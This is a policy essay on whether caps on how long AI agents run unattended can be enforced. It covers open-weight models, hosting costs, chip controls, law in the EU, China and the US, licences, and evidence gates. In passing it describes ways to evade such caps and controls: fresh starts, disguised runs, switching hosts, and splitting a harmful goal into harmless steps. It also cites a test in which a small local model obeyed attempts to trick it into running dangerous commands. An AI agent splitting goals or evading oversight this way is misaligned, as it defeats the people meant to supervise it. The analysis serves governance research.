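Some evidence suggests that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on the long simulated attack, where it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats the long-attack comparison as weaker evidence because it has few long attacks to test with and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

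Kimi K3's result on the same attack points in the same direction, since its success rate of one in ten is well below the 35 per cent that the simple calculation gives for a six-month lag. The shortfall may be due to chance, or to a weakness in hacking that would not affect other work. On exploit development, a narrower skill, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

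Small differences in reliability add up over a long run. Suppose a job needs 400 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets 99.5 per cent of steps right will finish the job 13 per cent of the time, and a model that gets 99 per cent right will finish it 2 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, the same models would succeed 90 and 82 per cent of the time. The effect is usually weaker in practice because real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, but better models are also better at repairing them.

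The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that open-weight models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will increasingly take over repetitive automation, while closed developers may pull ahead in some areas by training on feedback from their users. If so, a cap would withhold little from someone who wants an agent to process invoices all weekend, but more from someone who wants it to carry out one difficult project in that time.

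A 24-hour cap would mostly affect very large batches of simple work and the hardest single tasks. People with simple work could still switch easily to open-weight models, but those with the hardest tasks would lose the most by switching.

### Will developers keep releasing weights?

The argument from open weights assumes that developers will keep publishing strong models, which they have commercial reasons to do. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computers and spreads the model further than Moonshot AI could alone. Developers outside China also publish open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026.

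Other developers keep their best models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg. Moonshot AI now sells API access before publishing weights, though the planned delay was only 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. A company could lengthen the delay if API sales became more valuable than wide adoption. According to Interconnects, the long-term outlook for open models depends more on economics than on technical ability.

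Open-weight developers may also depend on the closed models they are trying to match. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Reuters, one US official considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at exploits than expected from its general scores. If closed providers prevented distillation, open-weight models would probably fall further behind, but how far depends on which of these accounts is right.

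Existing models would stay in use even if all new releases stopped, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. If K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model for a year after its release, it would be about 14 months behind the closed frontier. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, its horizon would be about a tenth as long as the frontier's. A cap on closed models would then withhold far more than it does now, but anyone able to run K3.1 Pro could still use it for every job it can already do.

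## Who hosts open-weight models, and whether hosts could apply a cap

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Everyone else has to run it on someone else's computers, whose owners might be able to limit how long an agent works. The fourth step in the case against caps is the opposite claim, that neither hosts nor the law can reach people who run open-weight models.

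### Open weights on other people's machines

A customer can buy access to the open-weight model Kimi K3 from its developer, Moonshot AI, or from an inference host. OpenRouter, a marketplace, passes requests on to hosts. People with more technical skill can install the model on processors rented from a cloud company or on hardware they buy. Only those who own the hardware can run the model without involving another company.

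Users may not notice whether a model is running locally or in the cloud. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, also offers a cloud version of Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6.

Download counts don't show how many people run models themselves, and local use leaves no central record. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim of over a billion downloads of its Qwen models and more than 200,000 developers using them. That would be up to 5,000 downloads per developer, so many of the downloads probably come from automated systems fetching the same files again. For the largest models, the price of the hardware is a better guide to how many people run them.

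### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes ten H200s.

In practice the model needs more. Hyperstack, a cloud company, calculated that the released files total 1.56 terabytes, which would fill eleven H200s and part of a twelfth. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The largest clouds rent H200s only in servers of eight, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes a working installation on two such servers.

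Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists one H200 at $4.59 an hour. Ten would cost $1,102 a day and sixteen $1,763. The largest clouds charge $10.00 to $10.60 an hour, so sixteen would cost about $3,800 to $4,100 a day. Among smaller companies, sixteen would cost from $1,340 to $2,420 a day at the July rates in Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026).

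The table compares Kimi K3 with two smaller models, using the Jarvislabs rate for rented hardware. The last row assumes a graphics card that draws 350 watts and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 TB | Two servers with eight H200s each | $1,763 in rent |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | One server with eight H200s | $881 in rent |
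| A model with 27 billion parameters | 13.5 GB | One consumer graphics card | $1.26 in electricity |

Running a single agent through an inference host costs far less than renting servers. Thunder Compute's guide to Kimi K3 lists hosted prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the ten-hour database job starts a new conversation every half-hour, its input costs $63. Renting sixteen H200s for those ten hours costs $734.

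But a company whose agents run about 28 such jobs a day would pay as much for hosted input as for renting two servers, assuming the servers could handle all the jobs. So the customers with the most unattended agents have the strongest financial reason to leave a host, even if the host applies no cap.

Servers may also be hard to get. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly price of renting an H100, the H200's predecessor, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Capacity for rent without a contract had sold out, so someone who reached a host's cap might not be able to find sixteen processors within a day.

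Hobbyists are looking for cheaper ways to host large models. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so a computer can keep most of the model in ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes doing this on an old server with two AMD processors and a graphics card.

The speed of such a machine depends mainly on how fast it can read its memory. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes. If the server's 16 memory channels each deliver 25.6 gigabytes a second, it can read all the parameters about eight times a second, producing one token each time. The graphics card would speed this up somewhat. But if each of the database job's 400 calls produced 1,000 tokens, writing them at eight tokens a second would take 14 hours, and reading the input would take longer still. An agent on this machine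 could run all week and nobody could stop it from outside, but it would get much less done.

### What fits on one graphics card

A model with 27 billion parameters needs only 13.5 gigabytes for its weights. A consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold them and have about ten left for the text the agent is working with. Anyone with a good gaming computer can therefore run such a model without any host seeing it.

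Such a model can do a lot of simple work unattended. METR's five-minute time horizon for a 72-billion-parameter model in 2025 would cover labelling a photograph or sorting an email. A scaffold can repeat a task like that thousands of times over a weekend. Newer models of 27 billion parameters can probably manage somewhat longer tasks, but they are a poor substitute for Kimi K3 on a difficult project, where each step depends on the ones before it.

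Some small models are also easier to mislead. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) tested OpenClaw with a security layer that checks each tool call before the scaffold carries it out. When they tried to trick the agent into running dangerous commands, a local Qwen model with 7 billion parameters complied, and the security layer had to block the commands. A larger DeepSeek model, running remotely, mostly refused on its own.

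Size is only part of the explanation. A small Gemma model running on a 6-gigabyte graphics card refused four of eight attacks, and the security layer blocked the other four. These are small tests, but they suggest that some of the models that could never be capped need supervision more than the large hosted ones do.

### Why people run models locally

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely analysed 134 of the most discussed posts.

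Many members wanted control over their tools. One complained that unannounced updates to a provider's API had broken their workflows. Others didn't want to send private data to a company. One of them used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. Some wanted models without the safety filters of commercial products, for horror stories or erotic role-play.

Cost also counted both for and against running models on personal hardware. Once people own the hardware, another hour of use costs only electricity, and members said this encouraged them to experiment, including with complex agents. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that Apple hardware would have to run at full capacity for six years to match the cost of using OpenAI's models.

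Members also said that people were put off running models locally because installation was difficult, the software changed constantly, and open models generally lagged behind closed ones. These obstacles would slow down someone who wanted to escape a cap, though a coding agent can now help with the installation.

Lee and colleagues report no motives related to limits on running time, since providers had no such limits. But a cap is the sort of outside control that members disliked. Some objected to a California bill, SB-1047, because its "kill switch" requirement didn't fit open-source distribution. The study can't show how many people would leave a host over a cap, because it reports themes rather than percentages, its subjects are enthusiasts, and the posts predate most of today's long-running agents.

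### Half a million copies of OpenClaw

Sidik and Rokach cite a count of more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, several times The Next Web's April estimate. Neither figure measures the number of users, because an internet scan misses agents behind home routers and includes abandoned test installations and multiple copies belonging to one person.

The most important point for a cap is that these counts cover scaffolds, not local models, and many of the agents call a remote model. Anthropic's models probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic until the April cut-off. Sidik and Rokach also ran OpenClaw with small local models, but their main tests used DeepSeek's model through a cloud API.

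The spread of OpenClaw in China in early 2026 suggests who these users are. Gordon describes nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. Other engineers charged 500 yuan, about $72, for a home visit. People who need help installing a scaffold are unlikely to set up two servers of H200s. If they want a strong model, they will get it from a provider or a host, and that company could refuse their requests.

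### What a host could limit

The two kinds of host differ greatly in how much they can see of an agent's activity. An inference host runs the model and receives each prompt, so it sees about as much as an API provider does. A cloud company that only rents out processors knows which machines a customer is renting and how heavily they are used, but it doesn't normally see what the customer runs on them.

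| Measure | Inference host | Cloud company renting bare processors |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out | Could refuse further requests in a run it recognises | Could end the rental, whatever the machine is doing |
| Customer identification | Could check who holds the account | Could check who rents the machines |
| Logging | Could record the times and contents of requests | Could record rental hours, processor load and network traffic |
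| Refusal of service | Could close the account | Could take back the machines |

A cloud company can't easily measure how long an agent has been running. If a customer keeps two rented servers busy day and night for a month, the company may not be able to tell whether they are running one agent that nobody has checked for weeks or answering thousands of short questions from the customer's staff. The agent's scaffold may also be on a laptop in another country, so the agent could resume from its notes with another model after the rental ends.

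An inference host could use the same methods as an API provider, such as matching the histories of successive requests. It would face the same difficulties with fresh starts and disguised runs. A marketplace such as OpenRouter adds another difficulty because it can send an agent's requests to different hosts. Each host would then see only some of the requests, though the marketplace could see the whole sequence.

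Competition makes it harder for inference hosts to impose a cap than for companies with their own closed models. A customer who leaves Anthropic over a cap gives up Claude, but one who switches between Kimi K3 hosts keeps the same weights and usually has to change only an address and a key in the scaffold's settings. A host that introduced a cap by itself would probably lose most of the customers the cap was meant to restrain.

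The model's developer could get round this by imposing the same terms on all the large hosts. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 already requires a company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially, if the company and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. The threshold covers all of their revenue, so a large cloud company needs an agreement even if its Kimi business is small.

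Moonshot could write an autonomy cap into those agreements, but the published licence contains no cap and Moonshot has little commercial reason to add one. A cap would also miss small hosts and companies that run the model for internal use, however many agents they have, because neither needs an agreement. At $63 per job, a small host could sell the input for more than 300,000 database jobs a year before reaching the $20 million threshold. Other models have their own licences, and a permissive licence gives the developer no control over hosts.

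A government could instead require every inference host in its territory to apply a cap, which would remove the advantage an uncapped host has over domestic competitors. Casual users of OpenClaw would probably notice the limit, but they could still buy access to the same weights from a host abroad. For hosts, the critics' fourth step is therefore too strong as a claim about what is technically possible, but fairly sound as a prediction of what they will do unless someone compels them.

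### Knowing who rents the processors

In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the companies would collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, among other details. They would also have to look into any foreign owner with at least 25 per cent of a customer. If a company couldn't verify a customer's identity, it would have to take steps such as extra monitoring or closing the account.

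The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and later US measures have been narrower. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes officials requiring customer checks as a condition of particular export licences, such as those for certain chips going to China.

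A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

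The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. A Chinese company could rent the sixteen needed for Kimi K3 and stay far below the threshold. American and European customers aren't covered at all.

These measures govern foreign access to computing power, and none of them limits what an agent does with it. Verifying customers' identities would still help enforce a cap. If an agent caused damage from a rented server, investigators could identify who rented it, and a customer banned by one company would find it harder to return under another name. But the 2024 proposal would require verification only for foreign customers, so an American who ignored a cap could go on renting as before.

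### Controls built into chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes putting the controls in the processor, because every model has to run on physical chips and very few companies design and make the advanced ones. People can easily remove safeguards from a model. In one experiment cited in the paper, ten harmful training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, and the same attack worked on an open-weight model. On this argument, keeping weights secret doesn't solve the problem, and restricting access leaves countries without advanced computing dependent on a few foreign companies.

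Several technologies could support such controls. The most ambitious is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal to seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The second processor could, for instance, confirm that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing anything else about the run. Researchers have also built prototypes on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter.

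*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests three rules to begin with:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only in registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copies.
- Chips would report at regular intervals that they still comply, and would lose some of their capabilities if they missed the deadline.

None of these would limit an agent's running time, and the paper says they are not meant to restrict how people deploy models. But some of the parts could help enforce a cap. One of the prototypes, Keyfort, includes a clock inside the protected area. A scaffold running there would have a timer that its owner couldn't reset. The first step in the case against caps is that no such timer exists.

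The owner could still copy the weights to an ordinary scaffold outside the protected area. To prevent this, the chip would have to refuse to run the model with any unapproved software, so it would need to recognise the model even after someone had retrained or compressed it. It would also need to determine which requests belonged to one run and whether a person had really reviewed the work, whereas recording training runs requires none of this information.

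*The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges several other limits. Full controls would mostly come with new chips, so existing chips would work without them for years. Most trusted execution environments run on general-purpose processors, and in one set of tests graphics processors ran models about 12 times as fast on average. Some machines have no internet connection, although a chip could carry a licence that expired unless renewed. Smuggling would continue, but smuggled chips would still contain their controls. In December 2025 US authorities announced they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors.

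The paper responds that controls don't have to cover every chip to be worthwhile, because the uncontrolled share shrinks as new hardware replaces old. This argument is more convincing for a model that needs sixteen data-centre processors than for one that runs on a gaming card, because people will be able to run today's 27-billion-parameter models on today's cards for as long as the cards last.

Chip controls also face serious objections over privacy and power. Vipra, a researcher cited in the paper, warns that governments could use them to monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance technology tends to spread beyond its original purpose. Heim, another researcher cited there, observes that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from buying the chips. A company or country that controlled the standard would gain power over everyone who depended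 on it.

The proposed safeguards would divide that power. Several parties would have to sign an instruction before a chip executed it, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. Tamper-evident logs would record each use of the controls, the rules would expire unless renewed, and civil society groups would have a formal role in oversight. Open standards would keep one manufacturer from controlling the system.

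These safeguards make most sense for rare decisions about very large computing projects. To enforce an autonomy cap, the chip would have to monitor ordinary work continuously, including the documents and conversations that many members of r/LocalLLaMA run models at home to keep private. That much surveillance would be hard to justify for enforcing a four-hour limit on an agent that sorts photographs.

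## Legal duties on people who run their own agents

Osogami accepts that some people will find technical ways around a cap, but argues that the law can still hold developers and deployers accountable. The owner of a scaffold can edit a timer but not a legal penalty, though the penalty deters only people who think they might face it.

### When a fine deters

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person compares the gain from breaking a rule, G, with the fine, F, multiplied by the chance of being caught, p. The fine deters when

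p × F > G

Suppose the law caps agent runs at four hours, and an owner gains $200 by letting an agent work through the night. A fine of $10,000 per run would deter any owner who thinks the chance of being caught is above 2 per cent.

The authorities are far less likely to discover a hobbyist running an open-weight model at home, because no company sees the model calls and the only log is on the hobbyist's own disk. If they discover one such run in 10,000, a $10,000 fine amounts to an expected fine of $1 per run.

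A company has more people who might report it. Suppose 20 employees know that its agents run all night, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting this in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. An inspector who follows up the report can read the company's logs and fine it for every long run that year, so each run carries about a 33 per cent risk of a fine.

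| | Hobbyist at home | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one long run | $200 | $200 |
| Chance of a fine for that run | 0.01% | 33% |
| Expected fine at $10,000 a run | $1 | About $3,300 |
| Smallest fine that deters | $2 million | About $600 |

These figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot. If the hobbyist's risk were a hundred times higher, the expected fine would still be $100, half the gain.

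Companies also answer to auditors, who may ask how they control software that can move money, and to insurers, who could refuse to pay for damage caused by an agent that was running illegally. A freelancer working alone faces few of these pressures, and in this respect is more like a hobbyist than a company.

EU law limits how far a government could use large fines to make up for a low chance of detection. Penalties under the AI Act must be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and a $2 million fine for letting an agent sort photographs overnight would be hard to defend. Raising the chance of detection would mean monitoring private computers.

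The calculation leaves out people who obey laws out of habit or principle. There are probably many of them, and a legal cap would shorten some of their agents' runs even if nobody enforced it.

### Liability for damage

A victim of an agent's mistake has a reason to find out who ran it, so someone who runs an agent for a long time is more likely to face legal consequences if it causes harm. Liability can therefore work without anyone monitoring ordinary use.

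Liability still gives a private user only a weak reason to stop. Suppose one long run in 10,000 causes $500,000 of damage to other people, and the victims trace and successfully sue the operator half the time. The expected cost is $25 per run, well below the $200 gain. If the operator owns only $50,000, the victims can collect at most a tenth of the damage, and the expected cost falls to $2.50. A company with enough assets to pay for all the damage faces the full $25, and an insurer may offer it a lower premium in return for regular checks on its agents.

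A legal cap could strengthen these claims. A victim trying to persuade a court that leaving an agent alone for 14 hours was careless could point to the broken rule as evidence. The operator's logs would then be important for showing that the rule was broken, but a private operator might have deleted them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the EU, Chinese or US laws discussed here caps how long an agent may run. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it requires human oversight of some systems. Its duties depend on a person's role and the system's purpose.

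| Who | Main duties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model and summarise its training content | Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties |
| Scaffold author | Design for human oversight if the system is high-risk | Most open-source scaffolds are exempt |
| Business that deploys an agent | Assign overseers, monitor and keep logs if the system is high-risk | Many ordinary uses are not high-risk |
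| Private user | None as a deployer, if the use is purely personal | The whole activity |

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give regulators technical documentation on request and tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits. *Article 53* exempts models from both duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public and their licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute them. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

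The strongest open-weight models may well pass that threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, according to a rule of thumb that Osogami cites. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so by that count its training would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1. But the documentation duties concern the model and how its developer tested it, and don't make the developer responsible for how long somebody else's agent runs.

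Open-source scaffolds have a separate exemption. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally does not cover a system released under a free and open-source licence unless it is high-risk, falls under one of the Act's prohibitions, or has transparency duties, such as marking synthetic content. The law firm Orrick calls this exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024), but it is broad where run length is concerned. A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider specifies, so a scaffold offered as a general tool is unlikely to count as high-risk. A company that turns the same code into a product for screening job applicants probably takes on a provider's duties.

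Most questions about oversight therefore depend on whether the agent's use counts as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and controlling safety components in critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants for only two minutes would be on the list, but one that spends a night converting a company's database normally would not, even if it could destroy the company's records.

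In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output and halt them safely with a "stop" button or similar control. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The article doesn't set how often a person must check the system, but a regulator could argue that a highly autonomous agent needs a check every few hours.

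The same article has a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule requires human judgement just before a consequential decision, however long the system has been running.

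Businesses that use high-risk systems have their own duties under *Article 26*, also from the European Commission. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. Telling workers would raise the chance of detection in the deterrence calculation, because more people would know about the agent.

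If the provider's instructions told deployers to check an agent every four hours, Article 26 would make that advice close to a legal cap. But this would depend on the provider choosing to include the instruction, and a business that built its own high-risk agent would be writing instructions for itself.

Private users are mostly exempt from these duties. The Act excludes the obligations of individuals who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". A hobbyist who writes a scaffold might still count as its provider, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. That would matter mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which few hobbyists run. A freelancer who runs the same agent for a client is a deployer, but an inspector would have as much trouble locating the freelancer's computer as the hobbyist's.

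Most of the oversight duties are also still in the future. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, delayed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
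| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the delay did not suspend duties already in force. But as of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. Once they do, they will generally cover systems already in use only after their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

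The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that will assess high-risk systems. The code helps a regulator record which organisations can assess agents, but it does not limit the agents themselves.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can inspect companies it directly supervises, order them to keep documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on those that refuse to cooperate. A company with annual turnover of €73 million could be fined up to €10,000 a day for refusing an inspection. The Office has five years to act on a violation, but a deployer may be free to delete its logs after six months.

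These powers suit large, visible companies. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August. National authorities will share the work of supervising AI systems, but neither they nor the EU could find large numbers of agents on home computers.

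### China and the United States

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company that sells access to a hosted agent therefore has duties that a person running a private copy does not. The measures set no maximum running time for either.

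Officials have dealt with OpenClaw mainly through warnings and workplace restrictions. In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks, and urged organisations to check their network exposure and access controls. Bloomberg reported in March that Chinese authorities had moved to stop state-run enterprises and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers. Such an order is easier to enforce than a rule for the whole population because the employer controls the machines and can discipline staff, but it doesn't cover employees' laptops at home.

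The US has no general federal law on how people supervise their own agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on the computation used in training, and President Trump later revoked it. The "AI Kill Switch Act", introduced in Congress in July, is a bill and not law. Proposals to identify cloud customers would help investigators but would not limit what those customers run.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes further by requiring developers to disclose safety risks. It mainly covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its duties fall on developers, so someone who downloads a model and leaves it running all weekend has no duty under the act to report the run.

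Ordinary law still applies in all these places. A person whose agent breaks into a company's network may face prosecution or a lawsuit however long the attack took, but running an agent for a long time is not itself an offence.

### Licences and model cards

A developer could try to pass a cap on to users through the model's licence or an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. The developer could also recommend a limit in the model card, the document that describes the model on its download page.

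Few developers use these documents to restrict behaviour. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 85 per cent had an explicit licence, but only 21 per cent had an acceptable use policy. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation.

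Of the models, 61 per cent used permissive open-source licences. The most common, Apache 2.0, covered 223 models and grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute a model without requiring users to accept any terms. A developer that released a model under Apache 2.0 and separately told people not to run it for more than four hours would be contradicting its own licence. Alibaba's Qwen models have a similar problem. Most of them use Apache 2.0, but a separate usage policy, which the model cards don't mention, restricts what people may do.

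A custom licence avoids this contradiction but may be hard to enforce. Software licences rely on copyright, which normally requires a human author, so it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link and never clearly accepted. Chae and colleagues point out that even if the terms were binding, the developer would usually have no way to find out that someone had broken them.

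EU law gives developers a further reason to leave a cap out. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a licence loses the open-source exemption if it restricts sharing, for instance by forbidding commercial use. A limit on running time would also restrict use, so a smaller developer that added one might have to produce documentation it could otherwise skip. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption anyway, so their developers have less reason to leave a cap out.

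Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models, with an acceptable use policy attached. They also suggest asking people to accept the terms before downloading, and letting hosting sites remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These steps would make the terms easier to enforce against a company that downloads from the official page, but would do little about someone who gets a copy from a friend.

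Documentation might help more than prohibition. A model card could list the longest unattended runs the developer had tested and describe how they failed. A careful company could use this to decide how often to check its agents. After an accident, a victim could show that the operator had ignored a published warning, which would strengthen a negligence claim.

### Asking for evidence where the agent acts

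An agent on a private computer usually has to go through someone else's system before it can affect other people much. For example, a bank has to accept its payment, or a pharmacy its prescription. Regulators could place the legal duty on the operators of those systems instead of on the agent's owner.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes how this could work, using professions such as medicine as a model. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. Similarly, an agent could plan freely but would be unable to carry out certain high-risk actions by itself.

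To put new software into use, for instance, the agent would go through four steps:

1. It tells a gatekeeper, which the paper calls a hub, what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks independent services for that evidence. One confirms that the software passed its tests, another that reviewers approved it, and a third that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each service signs its answer, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
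3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and then applies a fixed rule. In the paper's example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80 per cent of the code, at least two reviewers must approve, and no review comments may remain unresolved.
4. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It records the decision in a log designed to reveal later changes.

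The agent can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the other services' signing keys, and it can't reuse old evidence because each signature covers one request. Retraining the model or rewriting the scaffold would not change this. The hub needs evidence of whether the tests passed, but not of which model wrote the code or how long it took.

Whether a hub works for a self-hosted agent depends on who runs it. An owner who runs the hub can switch it off as easily as a timer, but can't switch off one run by a bank. The law would also be a stronger deterrent with hubs run by outside organisations, because it would apply to banks, pharmacies and other organisations that regulators already know and inspect.

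An evidence requirement and a timer catch different things. The table assumes the agent's owner has left the timer on, which is the best case for a cap.

| What the agent does | Four-hour timer | Evidence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to release untested software after ten minutes | No effect | Blocks the release |
| Works for 14 hours on its owner's files | Pauses it after four hours | No effect |
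| Takes 1,000 steps that are harmless separately but harmful together | May interrupt the sequence | Allows any step with valid evidence |
| Breaks into a server through a software flaw | Limits the time available | No effect, because the agent never asks permission |

The third row describes the problem that led Osogami to propose a cap. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could split a harmful goal into legitimate steps, and suggests adding human review for unusual patterns. This would be hard to organise if the steps went through different companies, since each would see only its own part.

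The method also depends on people choosing the right actions to protect and writing sensible rules for them. If someone steals a service's signing key, the hub will accept false evidence. Facts can change between the check and the action, as when a regulator withdraws a doctor's licence, so the evidence has to expire quickly. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept and worked examples for software and prescribing. These show how the parts fit together, but not how well the method would withstand a determined attacker.

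A service could combine this approach with an autonomy cap by also asking for a signed statement that a named person had reviewed the agent's work within the last four hours. An agent could still run all week at home, but it would need a recent review before it could transfer money. The service would rely on the reviewer's honesty, though a false statement would at least leave a record of the reviewer's name.

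Many services would first have to change how they identify their customers. If an agent logs in with its owner's password, a service may be unable to tell the agent from the owner. A rule that applied only to agents would then be easy to avoid, so the service would have to demand the same evidence from everyone. That may be reasonable for a large transfer or a controlled drug, where people already accept extra checks, but few would accept them just to send an email.

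## Whether caps move long runs to uncapped models

When a cap stops a run on one system, the run's owner can restart it on another. The last step in the case against caps is the claim that most owners would do this, so caps would mostly move long runs to systems that nobody monitors. Whether a cap would then fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, depends on how many of the stopped hours resume elsewhere and how dangerous an hour is on each system.

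### The break-even point

Suppose a cap stops x hours of unsupervised work, each with an expected harm of r_c. Stopping them removes a risk of x·r_c. A share λ of those hours, the leakage rate, reappears without a cap. If each of these hours carries a risk of r_u, together they add λ·x·r_u. The cap therefore changes the total risk by

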